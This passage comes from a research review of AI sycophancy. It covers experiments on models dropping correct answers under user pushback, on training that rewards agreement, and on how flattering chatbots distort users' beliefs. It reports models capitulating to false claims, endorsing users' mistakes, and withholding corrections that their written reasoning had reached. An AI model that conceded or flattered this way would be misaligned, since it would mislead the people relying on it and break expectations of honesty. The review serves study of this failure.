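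When sessions in which the adviser agreed with the user are included, a right adviser raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, and a wrong one lowered it from about 61% to 37%. These effects nearly cancelled out because the adviser was right about half the time. If it had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 79%, far higher than the roughly 62% they achieved alone but lower than the 90% they would have reached by accepting all its answers.

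Like the experiments with misleading models, consultancy measures how people cope with a wrong adviser, not how often ordinary assistants are wrong. Michael and colleagues themselves described it as a worst case. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human judges, notes that consultancy has been criticized as a benchmark. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by using a version in which the consultant is not forced to argue for false answers.

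The most recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger adviser and less familiar topics. The researchers divided 507 people among five formats and arranged for about half the judges in each format to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged only one claim, about a little-known development in science or technology, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

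People who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8% accuracy, a change well within chance. People who read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debates were fixed transcripts, so the readers couldn't ask anything, and reading a rival's case seems to have helped more than questioning one side. But the readers had started lower and had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be chance with groups of this size.

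In another format, groups of two to four people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion had helped a lot in the logic puzzles described earlier, where one member could demonstrate the right answer to the rest. These judges had only just read about the technology in question and could not demonstrate the right answer to each other.

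Language models have also acted as judges in these experiments, with less consistent results. In the same study, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%.

### Whether the questions helped

Khan and colleagues tested whether judges are more accurate when they can take part in a debate. Some human judges could ask either side for clarification or question them after each round, while others read a finished transcript. The two groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Perhaps the opposing debater knew the story well enough to be asking the hard questions already.

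A person with a single adviser has no such help. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human consultancies that judges had got wrong and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. In a few other sessions, careful questioning drew out the key evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the same failure was the most common error with AI consultants.

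No experiment has compared people who can ask their own questions about a single adviser's case with people who see the same case but can't ask any. Khan and colleagues had human judges read transcripts of finished consultancies, but those transcripts already included a language model's questions and the adviser's answers.

The transcripts from Jones and colleagues give only indirect evidence. About half the participants asked the adviser for evidence or clarification or tested its logic, and about three in ten openly disagreed with it. Conversation length had no consistent relationship with resistance to persuasion. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not. Advisers who flattered the participant in their first message won more often, even after controlling for how the participant opened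 the conversation.

The two settings also differed in the evidence people could get by asking questions. A judge in the story experiments could ask for a passage and know that the text shown was genuine. A student who asked GPT-4.5 for proof got another argument from it, and 94% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer contained at least one false claim.

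## What language models do when a user says they are wrong

The AI advisers in the previous experiments had instructions to defend an assigned answer. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions and often concede. Tests with scripted objections can show how often a model concedes, and whether it concedes more often when the objection is right, but not what users end up believing.

### How training can reward agreement

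In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that sycophancy was common among the assistants then in use. Around the same time, Laban and colleagues found that models often dropped a right answer after a single follow-up such as "Are you sure?", and that the wording of the follow-up mattered. *Not One Belief* (2026) lists other early studies with similar results, including one in which ChatGPT often failed to defend a correct answer against invalid arguments.

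Sharma and colleagues traced the problem partly to the human ratings that developers use in training. Typically, a model writes two answers to the same question and people choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who wrongly believes that Los Angeles is further west than Reno may prefer an answer that agrees. If enough raters do this, the reward model learns to score agreement itself highly, and the assistant learns to agree even when the raters would have noticed the mistake. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that this kind of training amplifies agreement whenever the reward model scores agreeing answers higher than correcting ones.

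Developers may have little commercial reason to remove sycophancy. A study in *Science* found some sycophancy in all 11 systems it tested, and found that people trust and prefer an AI more when it justifies their convictions (reported in Fortune, 2026). Training a model to sound friendly can also make it more sycophantic. Researchers at the University of Oxford retrained five models to sound warmer, and the warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026).

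It is less clear that preference training creates the tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. A 2022 study found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before any training on human ratings, and that this training neither added to the tendency nor removed it. A partial replication on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy in the versions without this training. Two studies from 2026 also disagree. In one, small models without this training abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, while the other found that capitulation grows mainly during preference training. The studies also differ in how they get a model that only continues text to hold a conversation. Preference training probably strengthens a tendency that some models already have, but nobody has established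 how much each stage of training contributes.

### What the 58% in SycEval counts

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a "sycophancy" rate of 58.19%, but most of the changes it counted were from wrong answers to right ones. People often miscite this figure as the rate at which models drop correct answers when users object.

The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. Another version of GPT-4o marked each answer as correct, incorrect or erroneous (irrelevant or a refusal). The researchers then sent rebuttals of four strengths. The first was only a statement that the model was wrong. The second added a claim to authority, the third a justification, and the fourth a citation with an abstract. A small model, Llama 3 8B, made up the supporting evidence.

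The rebuttal argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if the first was wrong. Fanous and colleagues counted any resulting change as sycophancy, calling it "progressive" if the model moved to a right answer and "regressive" if it moved to a wrong one.

| | Algebra | Medicine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies analysed | about 9,100 | about 6,240 | 15,345 |
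| Moved from wrong to right | 4,853 (53%) | 1,826 (29%) | 6,679 (43.52%) |
| Moved from right to wrong | 531 (6%) | 1,719 (28%) | 2,250 (14.66%) |

So three quarters of the changes behind the 58% were corrections. Corrections outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nine to one in algebra, but only barely in medicine. In this report's terms, all the changes were concessions, but only those from right to wrong could be capitulations. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes another test of sycophancy, criticises SycEval for treating justified changes of answer as sycophancy.

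Models dropped a right answer in 2,250 of all 15,345 replies, or 14.66%. That total includes replies that followed a wrong first answer, when the model had no right answer to drop, so 14.66% isn't the rate at which models dropped right answers when challenged. Calculating that rate requires the number of rebuttals against right answers, which Fanous and colleagues don't report.

Their figures do set a minimum for how often the models dropped right answers. In 6,679 replies, the models corrected a wrong first answer, so at most the other 8,666 replies followed a right one. The models therefore dropped the right answer in at least 26% of the replies that followed one, and in at least 39% for the medical questions alone. The exact rate depends on the missing number, as these hypothetical cases show.

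| Share of replies that followed a right first answer | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 87% |
| 40% | 37% | 73% |
| 25% | 59% | 58% |

The published totals could have come from models that were highly selective about when they conceded, or from models that conceded equally often whether the user was right or wrong. We therefore can't tell from the totals how well the models distinguished good objections from bad ones.

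The same problem affects comparisons between models. Gemini had the highest overall rate, at 62%, but the smallest share of moves from right to wrong, at 9%, compared with 14% for ChatGPT and 18% for Claude. Ranking the models by overall rate would put Gemini last, although it may have done the least harm to accuracy. Its share may also be low because it gave fewer right answers to begin with.

The design of the rebuttals affects the rates too. Whenever a model was wrong, the simulated user knew the right answer, whereas a real user might have offered a different wrong one. This makes corrections look easier than they would usually be. Half the rebuttals were also "preemptive", meaning that they anticipated the model's answer but were presented outside the conversation in which it was given. In algebra, these led models to switch to a wrong answer in 8.1% of replies, compared with 3.5% for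 objections within the conversation. The study also didn't test simply asking the question again, so some of the corrections may have come from having a second attempt rather than from the rebuttal.

Challenging only answers that a model clearly knows gives a cleaner measure of how often pushback makes it abandon correct answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options swapped places. Objections that gave no reason then changed 10.7% of Mistral-7B's answers and 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Both are small models.

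### Eight in ten of what?

UNESCO and University College London presented their report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, starting with simple disagreement and moving on to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

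About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, but this figure doesn't show how often models changed their answers. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, made the different and more alarming claim that eight out of ten systems changed their responses when users mildly disagreed or introduced fabricated claims.

The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) puts it at 31 to 35 percentage points across the 15 models. If the models started at about 90%, the figure Kitson gives for neutral questions, they lost a little over a third of their right answers, most of them at the first objection. That is a poor result for established science, but the share lost is far below the eight in ten a reader might assume.

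### Right answers that gave way more easily than wrong ones

The climate researchers challenged only right answers, but Kim, Luo and colleagues also challenged wrong ones in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026). They tested ten models on 897 medical cases that asked for a diagnosis and 1,000 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. They challenged each answer four times, using messages written by another model, o4-mini. The first message expressed mild confusion, the second repeated the objection or raised a related misconception, the third gave a personal counterexample and the fourth questioned the AI's credibility.

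| Share of first answers still held | Diagnosis, after one pushback | Diagnosis, after four | Yes/no/maybe, after one | Yes/no/maybe, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 81% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 83% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 49% | 55% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 16% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 5% | 54% | 14% |

The two Claude models changed more than half of their diagnoses when a user merely sounded confused. Most models changed their answers more often on the yes/no/maybe questions, even though the abstracts contained evidence for the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because short answers leave less room for caveats and supporting reasons.

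On those questions, nearly all the models dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones. By the fourth pushback, GPT-5 had changed 88% of its right answers but only 68% of its wrong ones. This is worse than conceding indiscriminately because, if the pattern held in ordinary use, a model sticking to its answer would be a sign that the answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that kept right answers more often than wrong ones, though it kept few of either.

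There may be a less troubling explanation. Kim and colleagues noticed that models tended to choose "maybe" and then stick to it, since an answer that expresses doubt is hard to dispute. If many of those answers were wrong, they would make models seem less likely to change wrong answers in general. The figures for wrong answers also don't measure how readily models accept correction, because the pushback was against whatever the model had said and not necessarily in favor of the correct answer. A model that moved from a wrong "yes" to a wrong "maybe" counted as having changed its answer but was no more accurate.

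The Claude results should also be read with some caution, because the researchers limited those models to 300 tokens (a few short paragraphs) and did not turn on their extended reasoning. Lee found that how much a model can write before it answers affects the balance between right answers lost and wrong ones corrected. When models had room to reason, even a challenge that contained no information could lead them to find their own mistakes. *Not One Belief*, by contrast, found that such challenges made models abandon right answers and did not lead them to correct wrong ones, perhaps because its short factual questions offered little to reason about.

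### Whether the model can check the claim

Yang and colleagues tested directly whether models give in because they can't check what the user says. They turned off extended reasoning in eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, and gave them 200 questions and tasks. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer or position three times. When there was a right answer, the user always pushed a wrong one.

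Some of the questions were logic puzzles. One might ask which pet the Dane owns, and the user might insist that it is the dog. The model may be able to rule that out with a single clue, or it may have to combine a dozen. The researchers wrote pairs of questions about the same puzzle so that the clues stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning needed to refute the user changed.

| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model endorsed it at the end |
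|---|---|
| A wrong answer on an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The rate reached 48% on puzzles that took 12 or 16 clues. Models that resisted on easier puzzles often checked the user's claim in their replies, for example by quoting the clue that contradicted it. An average over the whole table would mean little, because it would depend mostly on how many questions of each kind the test included. It would also mix errors with personal choices that have no right answer.

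Yang and colleagues found that models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles the model could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles it could not. Most concessions on the harder puzzles did not replace a right answer, so they hardly reduced the model's accuracy, but they still left the user with a wrong answer that the assistant had endorsed.

These concessions disappeared when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning effort. In about 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations, the models never adopted a wrong answer, and they solved nearly all the hard puzzles at the first attempt. These results slightly overstate Claude's improvement, because the analysis left out some replies that ran out of space on the largest problems. Reasoning can't help where a model has no way to check a claim. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed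 about 90% of users' personal choices with or without reasoning.

### Twenty-five rounds with a user who never gives up

A determined user can push back far more than three times. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. It was told never to change its mind. After reading each reply, it chose from a list of 24 tactics and wrote a new argument. Each conversation began with one of 100 questions that assumed something false. The model being tested "collapsed" when it asserted the false claim as its own view.

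| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 10 | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

Each figure includes between two and eight questions on which the model was wrong from the start. In a second set of conversations, based on social stereotypes, the same models gave in less often, in 20% to 62% of cases within 25 turns.

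Even within five turns, these rates are far higher than the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for established facts. One reason is probably that the user adapted to the model's replies, since Tang and colleagues found that models gave in much less when the objections were scripted in advance. The questions may also have been harder to check. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors under the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and it gave in only at turn 12.

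In that conversation, DeepSeek's written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the right position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, but the models often seem to have had the right answer and withheld it, unlike on the hard puzzles, where models followed the user because they had no answer of their own.

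The test measures how well a model holds its position in a long dispute, under conditions that few users would create, and giving in even once counts against it. It does not establish how closely its simulated users resemble real ones. Still, the results suggest that a test of three or four turns can make a model look more reliable than it would be in a longer dispute.

### Which objections work best

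*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* reviews research in which models usually shifted more when users offered a rival answer than when users only expressed doubt. In the medical tests, though, some models also changed their answers in response to doubt alone.

Giving an argument for a different answer can add to the effect of telling a model it is wrong, even when the argument is bad. In SycEval, rebuttals with a made-up citation and abstract produced the most changes to a wrong answer and the fewest to a right one, while the simplest rebuttals produced the most corrections. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer to a probability problem. Presenting a mistaken solution written by another model reduced performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. Some of the models that did best unaided were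 highly vulnerable to it. A plausible derivation with one wrong step is hard to distinguish from a good objection, and a model that ignored such derivations would also ignore many users who were right.

Rhetoric without relevant content does not seem to make models more likely to give way. Yang and colleagues added fallacies, such as appeals to authority or popularity, or displays of emotion to otherwise identical objections. Models gave way in 15.0% of conversations when the user only repeated the claim, 12.9% when the user added a fallacy and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal.

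Tang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about emotion. In their conversations, emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with a weakening of the model's position, which followed 44.3% of them. But the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. Yang and colleagues assigned the tactics in advance and kept the rest of the message the same, so their comparison is better evidence about whether a tactic causes the change. However, it covers only three pushes, so emotion might matter more in a long argument.

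In short conversations, most concessions come after the first objection. In Yang and colleagues' test, 84% of the final concessions first appeared at that point, close to the eight in ten in the climate test. A user can therefore learn a good deal from one objection about whether an assistant will stand by its answer, although the long conversations show that an assistant that holds firm at first may still give in later.

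### How far newer models differ

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) compared 60 models from 13 companies, released over about three years. Each model was tested on nine scripted scenes in which a user applies pressure over four turns. In one, a user who claims to teach maths insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In another, a parent wants to hear that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere. In the other seven, the user either asks for something the model should refuse, such as a false doctor's note, or wants encouragement for a bad plan.

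Newer and more capable models gave way less often. The correlation between how often a model gave way and its score on an index of general capability was −0.64 in the first three scenes and −0.69 in the six that Parikh added later. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always gave way less often. This contradicts an earlier finding that sycophancy grows as models get larger. Because newer models are nearly always more capable, the data can't show whether capability itself makes them firmer or developers have become better at training against sycophancy.

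In the later scenes, Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of conversations, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%. Much of this difference came from one scene, about a student who leaves nursing school a semester early to run an online shop. Every OpenAI model released in 2026 warned the student twice and then apologised for doing so, which Parikh counts as giving way. Most of those models gave way in no other scene. Many people would consider that reply kind, and it contains no false statement, so the ranking is weak evidence of which company's models best protect a user's factual beliefs.

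Anthropic's good result here also seems hard to reconcile with Claude's poor results in the medical tests. In Parikh's later scenes, every Claude model from the 4.5 generation onwards except the newest held its position every time. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 5% of its diagnoses in the medical tests. The difference makes sense if how firmly a model holds its position depends on what it can check. Any current model can verify the boiling point of water, but defending a disputed diagnosis takes a long argument, and Kim and colleagues gave Claude little space to make one.

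The climate results fit less well, because the best models answer textbook climate questions reliably and the 15 models still dropped about a third of their correct answers. The fabricated evidence can't explain this, since most of the changes came before it appeared. The mix of models or the wording of the questions may explain it.

Newer models seem to withstand wrong objections better, at least when the facts are easy to check and the dispute is short. They may also have become better at accepting correct objections, but that is much less certain. The user was always wrong in the factual questions that Parikh, Yang, Tang and the climate researchers used, so a model that never changed an answer would have scored perfectly. Fanous and colleagues did give models the right answer after a wrong one, but they tested models from 2024.

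## How an assistant that gives way affects the person's beliefs

The most direct test of how a concession affects users would randomly assign people who dispute a correct answer to an assistant that either concedes or holds firm, then measure their accuracy. The main experiments on sycophantic assistants come close, but in nearly all of them the assistant agrees with the person from the start, so the person has no answer to dispute.

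An assistant that disagrees and then gives in may be more convincing than one that agrees from the start, because it seems to have recognised a good argument. It may also be less convincing, because abandoning its own answer can make it look unreliable. Experiments in which the assistant agrees from the start are therefore only indirect evidence about arguing back. They do test what happens when an assistant leaves a mistaken belief uncorrected, as it also does when it gives in to someone who is wrong.

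### Novices with mistaken ideas

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 undergraduates to improve two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students knew the basics of machine learning but had many misconceptions about it. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

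Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model with access to the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. The researchers told only one chatbot to be sycophantic. They also asked students to write down their own ideas about the errors and start from those, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not clearly better than leaving the program alone.

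The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after the conversation, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their confidence moved towards the right answers with the less sycophantic chatbot but did not change significantly with the more sycophantic one. The estimated gap between the chatbots was about 22 points for lighter users of AI and about 4 for heavy users, although 24 students are too few for that difference to be reliable. The number of statements that students rated on the correct side of zero did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Sycophancy seems to have affected the students' confidence more than whether they judged statements true or false.

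Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally. But they spent 47% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot acting on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% of their time with the other. One student spent several rounds debugging irrelevant code that the chatbot had written to fit a mistaken idea. Afterwards, 17 of the 24 students described no difference in how agreeable the chatbots were. Some thought they had asked one of them worse questions.

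The less sycophantic chatbot had an advantage that ordinary assistants lack, because another model had already compared the student's ideas with the solutions. The experiment therefore measures the harm of withholding a readily available correction, which is probably greater than the harm of sycophancy in everyday use.

In most of these conversations, the sycophantic chatbot agreed with the student's idea straight away, so there was no dispute. One student using the less sycophantic chatbot thought the program could not be overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to do well on new ones). The chatbot correctly explained that it was, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

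### Examples that fit the user's guess

An assistant can also reinforce a mistake without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a number puzzle by Peter Wason. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two.

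Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule, and they could revise their guess, for three rounds in all. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. If someone guessed "up by two", for example, the sequence 8, 10, 12 would fit the guess, while 2, 8, 14 would contradict it.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
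|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Even in the most successful group, about 70% of people ended with the wrong rule, so a large drop in confidence made them more accurate. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident in guesses that were nearly always wrong.

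The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on finding the rule. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often when the sequences fitted their guess than when the sequences contradicted it, but the difference was not statistically significant. People using the ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than those using the contradicting one only on a one-sided test. The evidence that they did much worse than people given random sequences is much more convincing, though that comparison was exploratory. Before the final confidence rating, 16% of the random group dropped out, against 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of almost 24 points.

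Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to make participants feel intelligent and correct but none about choosing sequences. In that group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no fewer than with the ordinary chatbot. Participants in all five groups offered guesses and did not dispute answers, so this is again evidence about a chatbot that agrees from the start.

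### How a perfect reasoner can go wrong

It is tempting to blame such results on vanity or wishful thinking, but Batista and Griffiths argue that a user could go wrong with neither. Their user considers several possible rules and gives each a probability based on the data so far. She names one of them, *h\**, with a probability equal to her belief in it. A sycophantic chatbot then produces an example of the kind she would expect if *h\** were true, whatever the real rule is. She takes the example as ordinary evidence and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the rules she might name and the examples she might get,

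expected belief in any rule after the example = belief in that rule before it.

On average, then, she learns nothing. If 100 people each think rule A is 70% likely and rule B 30% likely, and B is true, their average belief in A stays at 70% however long they talk to the chatbot. But each person keeps getting examples that match what they say, so each drifts towards certainty. In the end, about 70 are sure of the wrong rule and 30 of the right one. If the examples had come from the real rule, nearly all of them would have ended up with B.

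Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated whole conversations of this kind. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation the claim is true, but she starts out giving it a 50% chance. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so six times in ten.
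2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it replies sycophantically, with whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

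The chatbot isn't given the correct answer and isn't designed to convince the user of either side. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% confident of the false side.

Each reported fact shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) toward one side or the other. Starting from 50%, she reaches 99% confidence in the false side once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. The chance of that is below 1% with an impartial chatbot. It is 50% with one that is always sycophantic, because she ends up believing whichever side she happens to voice first. Spirals were significantly more common even when one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer at every level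 of π, so invention alone doesn't account for the harm. The sycophantic chatbot does more harm because its replies match the user's opinions and then reinforce them.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. When the user voices the false side, a fact picked at random has a 40% chance of supporting her, but the chance that at least one of the two facts does is 64%. A sycophantic chatbot can choose which fact to report and so make evidence that favours the truth appear to favour her mistake.

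### If the user knows about the sycophancy

The user in that simulation updates her beliefs ideally, but she wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore ran it again with a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often the chatbot replies that way. She estimates this from the conversation while she judges the claim.

This user was much safer. If the chatbot nearly always sided with her, she noticed and gave its replies little weight, so her belief stayed close to 50%. She avoided a delusion but learned almost nothing about vaccines. Occasional sycophancy was harder for her to detect. Spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became rarer from about 0.6. A sycophantic chatbot that reported only true facts misled her more often than one that could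 also make things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention.

These remaining risks must be small. A reasoner whose beliefs about the chatbot are correct can't often be 99% sure of something false, so her chance of a spiral is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small rate still matters when a billion people use chatbots. But the large risks in their simulations apply to users who mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial one.

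Real users probably fall somewhere between the two. Chandra and colleagues describe two men whose delusions newspapers reported in 2025. Both came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them but kept believing it. But real users also have other sources of information, whereas the simulated user hears only from the chatbot.

The realistic value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70%, but they base this on SycEval's overall rates, which consist mostly of corrected errors.

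The simulation has no step in which the user rejects an answer, but she can voice one opinion in one round and the opposite in the next. A sycophantic chatbot then immediately switches to evidence for her new side. If she happens to switch from the true side to the false one, the effect is much like that of a chatbot giving in when a user rejects a correct answer.

### Sycophantic advice that improved decisions

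*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most important contrary evidence. In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose straight away. For others they first talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message stated their leaning.

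The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. After talking to it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up with beliefs 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no conversation. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected such advice to leave people further apart. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

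With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the conversations no longer brought people's views closer together. However, people did not end up significantly further apart than they would have without any conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that slanted advice still contains information. People's choices converged more after conversations in which the chatbot raised more objective facts or, on tasks with a right answer, mentioned a number close to it. Users may also expect some flattery and allow for it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits tentative evidence from Bo and colleagues that heavy users are harmed less. Neither of these differences was randomly assigned, so both patterns could have other causes.

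These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Bo and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a well-informed candid one, and Batista and Griffiths found their largest gap between an ordinary chatbot and random examples. Neither experiment had a group that worked without help. People can end up better informed with a sycophantic assistant than with none, but worse informed than with a candid one. The chatbot could also help more with a tax bill, which it can calculate, than with a number puzzle where participants learned mainly from its examples.

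A better average also doesn't rule out the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, which affect a minority of users over 100 rounds. The conversations in this experiment lasted at most four minutes. They began with a leaning rather than a disputed answer, so they can't show what happens when an assistant gives the right tax bill and then abandons it.

### Political attitudes and personal conflicts

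Some of the best-known experiments on sycophancy measured people's attitudes and confidence rather than their accuracy. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to the sycophantic chatbot. They considered that chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

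These results don't show that people became worse informed, because an extreme attitude isn't necessarily less accurate than a moderate one. The chatbots also validated or challenged views that people already held, rather than giving way in a dispute. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the experiments found effects on attitudes only from models made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable, not from standard models.

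Rathje and colleagues found that a one-sided selection of facts changed people's attitudes, while validation explained why they enjoyed the conversation. This agrees with the number puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that found sycophancy in all 11 systems it tested, also included three experiments on personal conflicts. In these, 2,405 Americans were randomly assigned to an AI response that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. In two experiments, participants read a single reply after imagining being the person in a dispute, adapted from an online forum, whom forum members had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds. The table gives the difference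 that the endorsing response made on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People trusted the human more, but the reply changed their judgement of the conflict about as much when they thought an AI had written it.

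For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is a rough standard for who was right, and endorsement moved people away from it. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so people who became surer of their own side may have become either more or less accurate. The design also had no neutral response, so part of each difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than from endorsement making them surer. Participants who read a reply could not dispute it, and in the live chat the sycophantic model supported their position throughout.

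### Telling the assistant how to handle pushback

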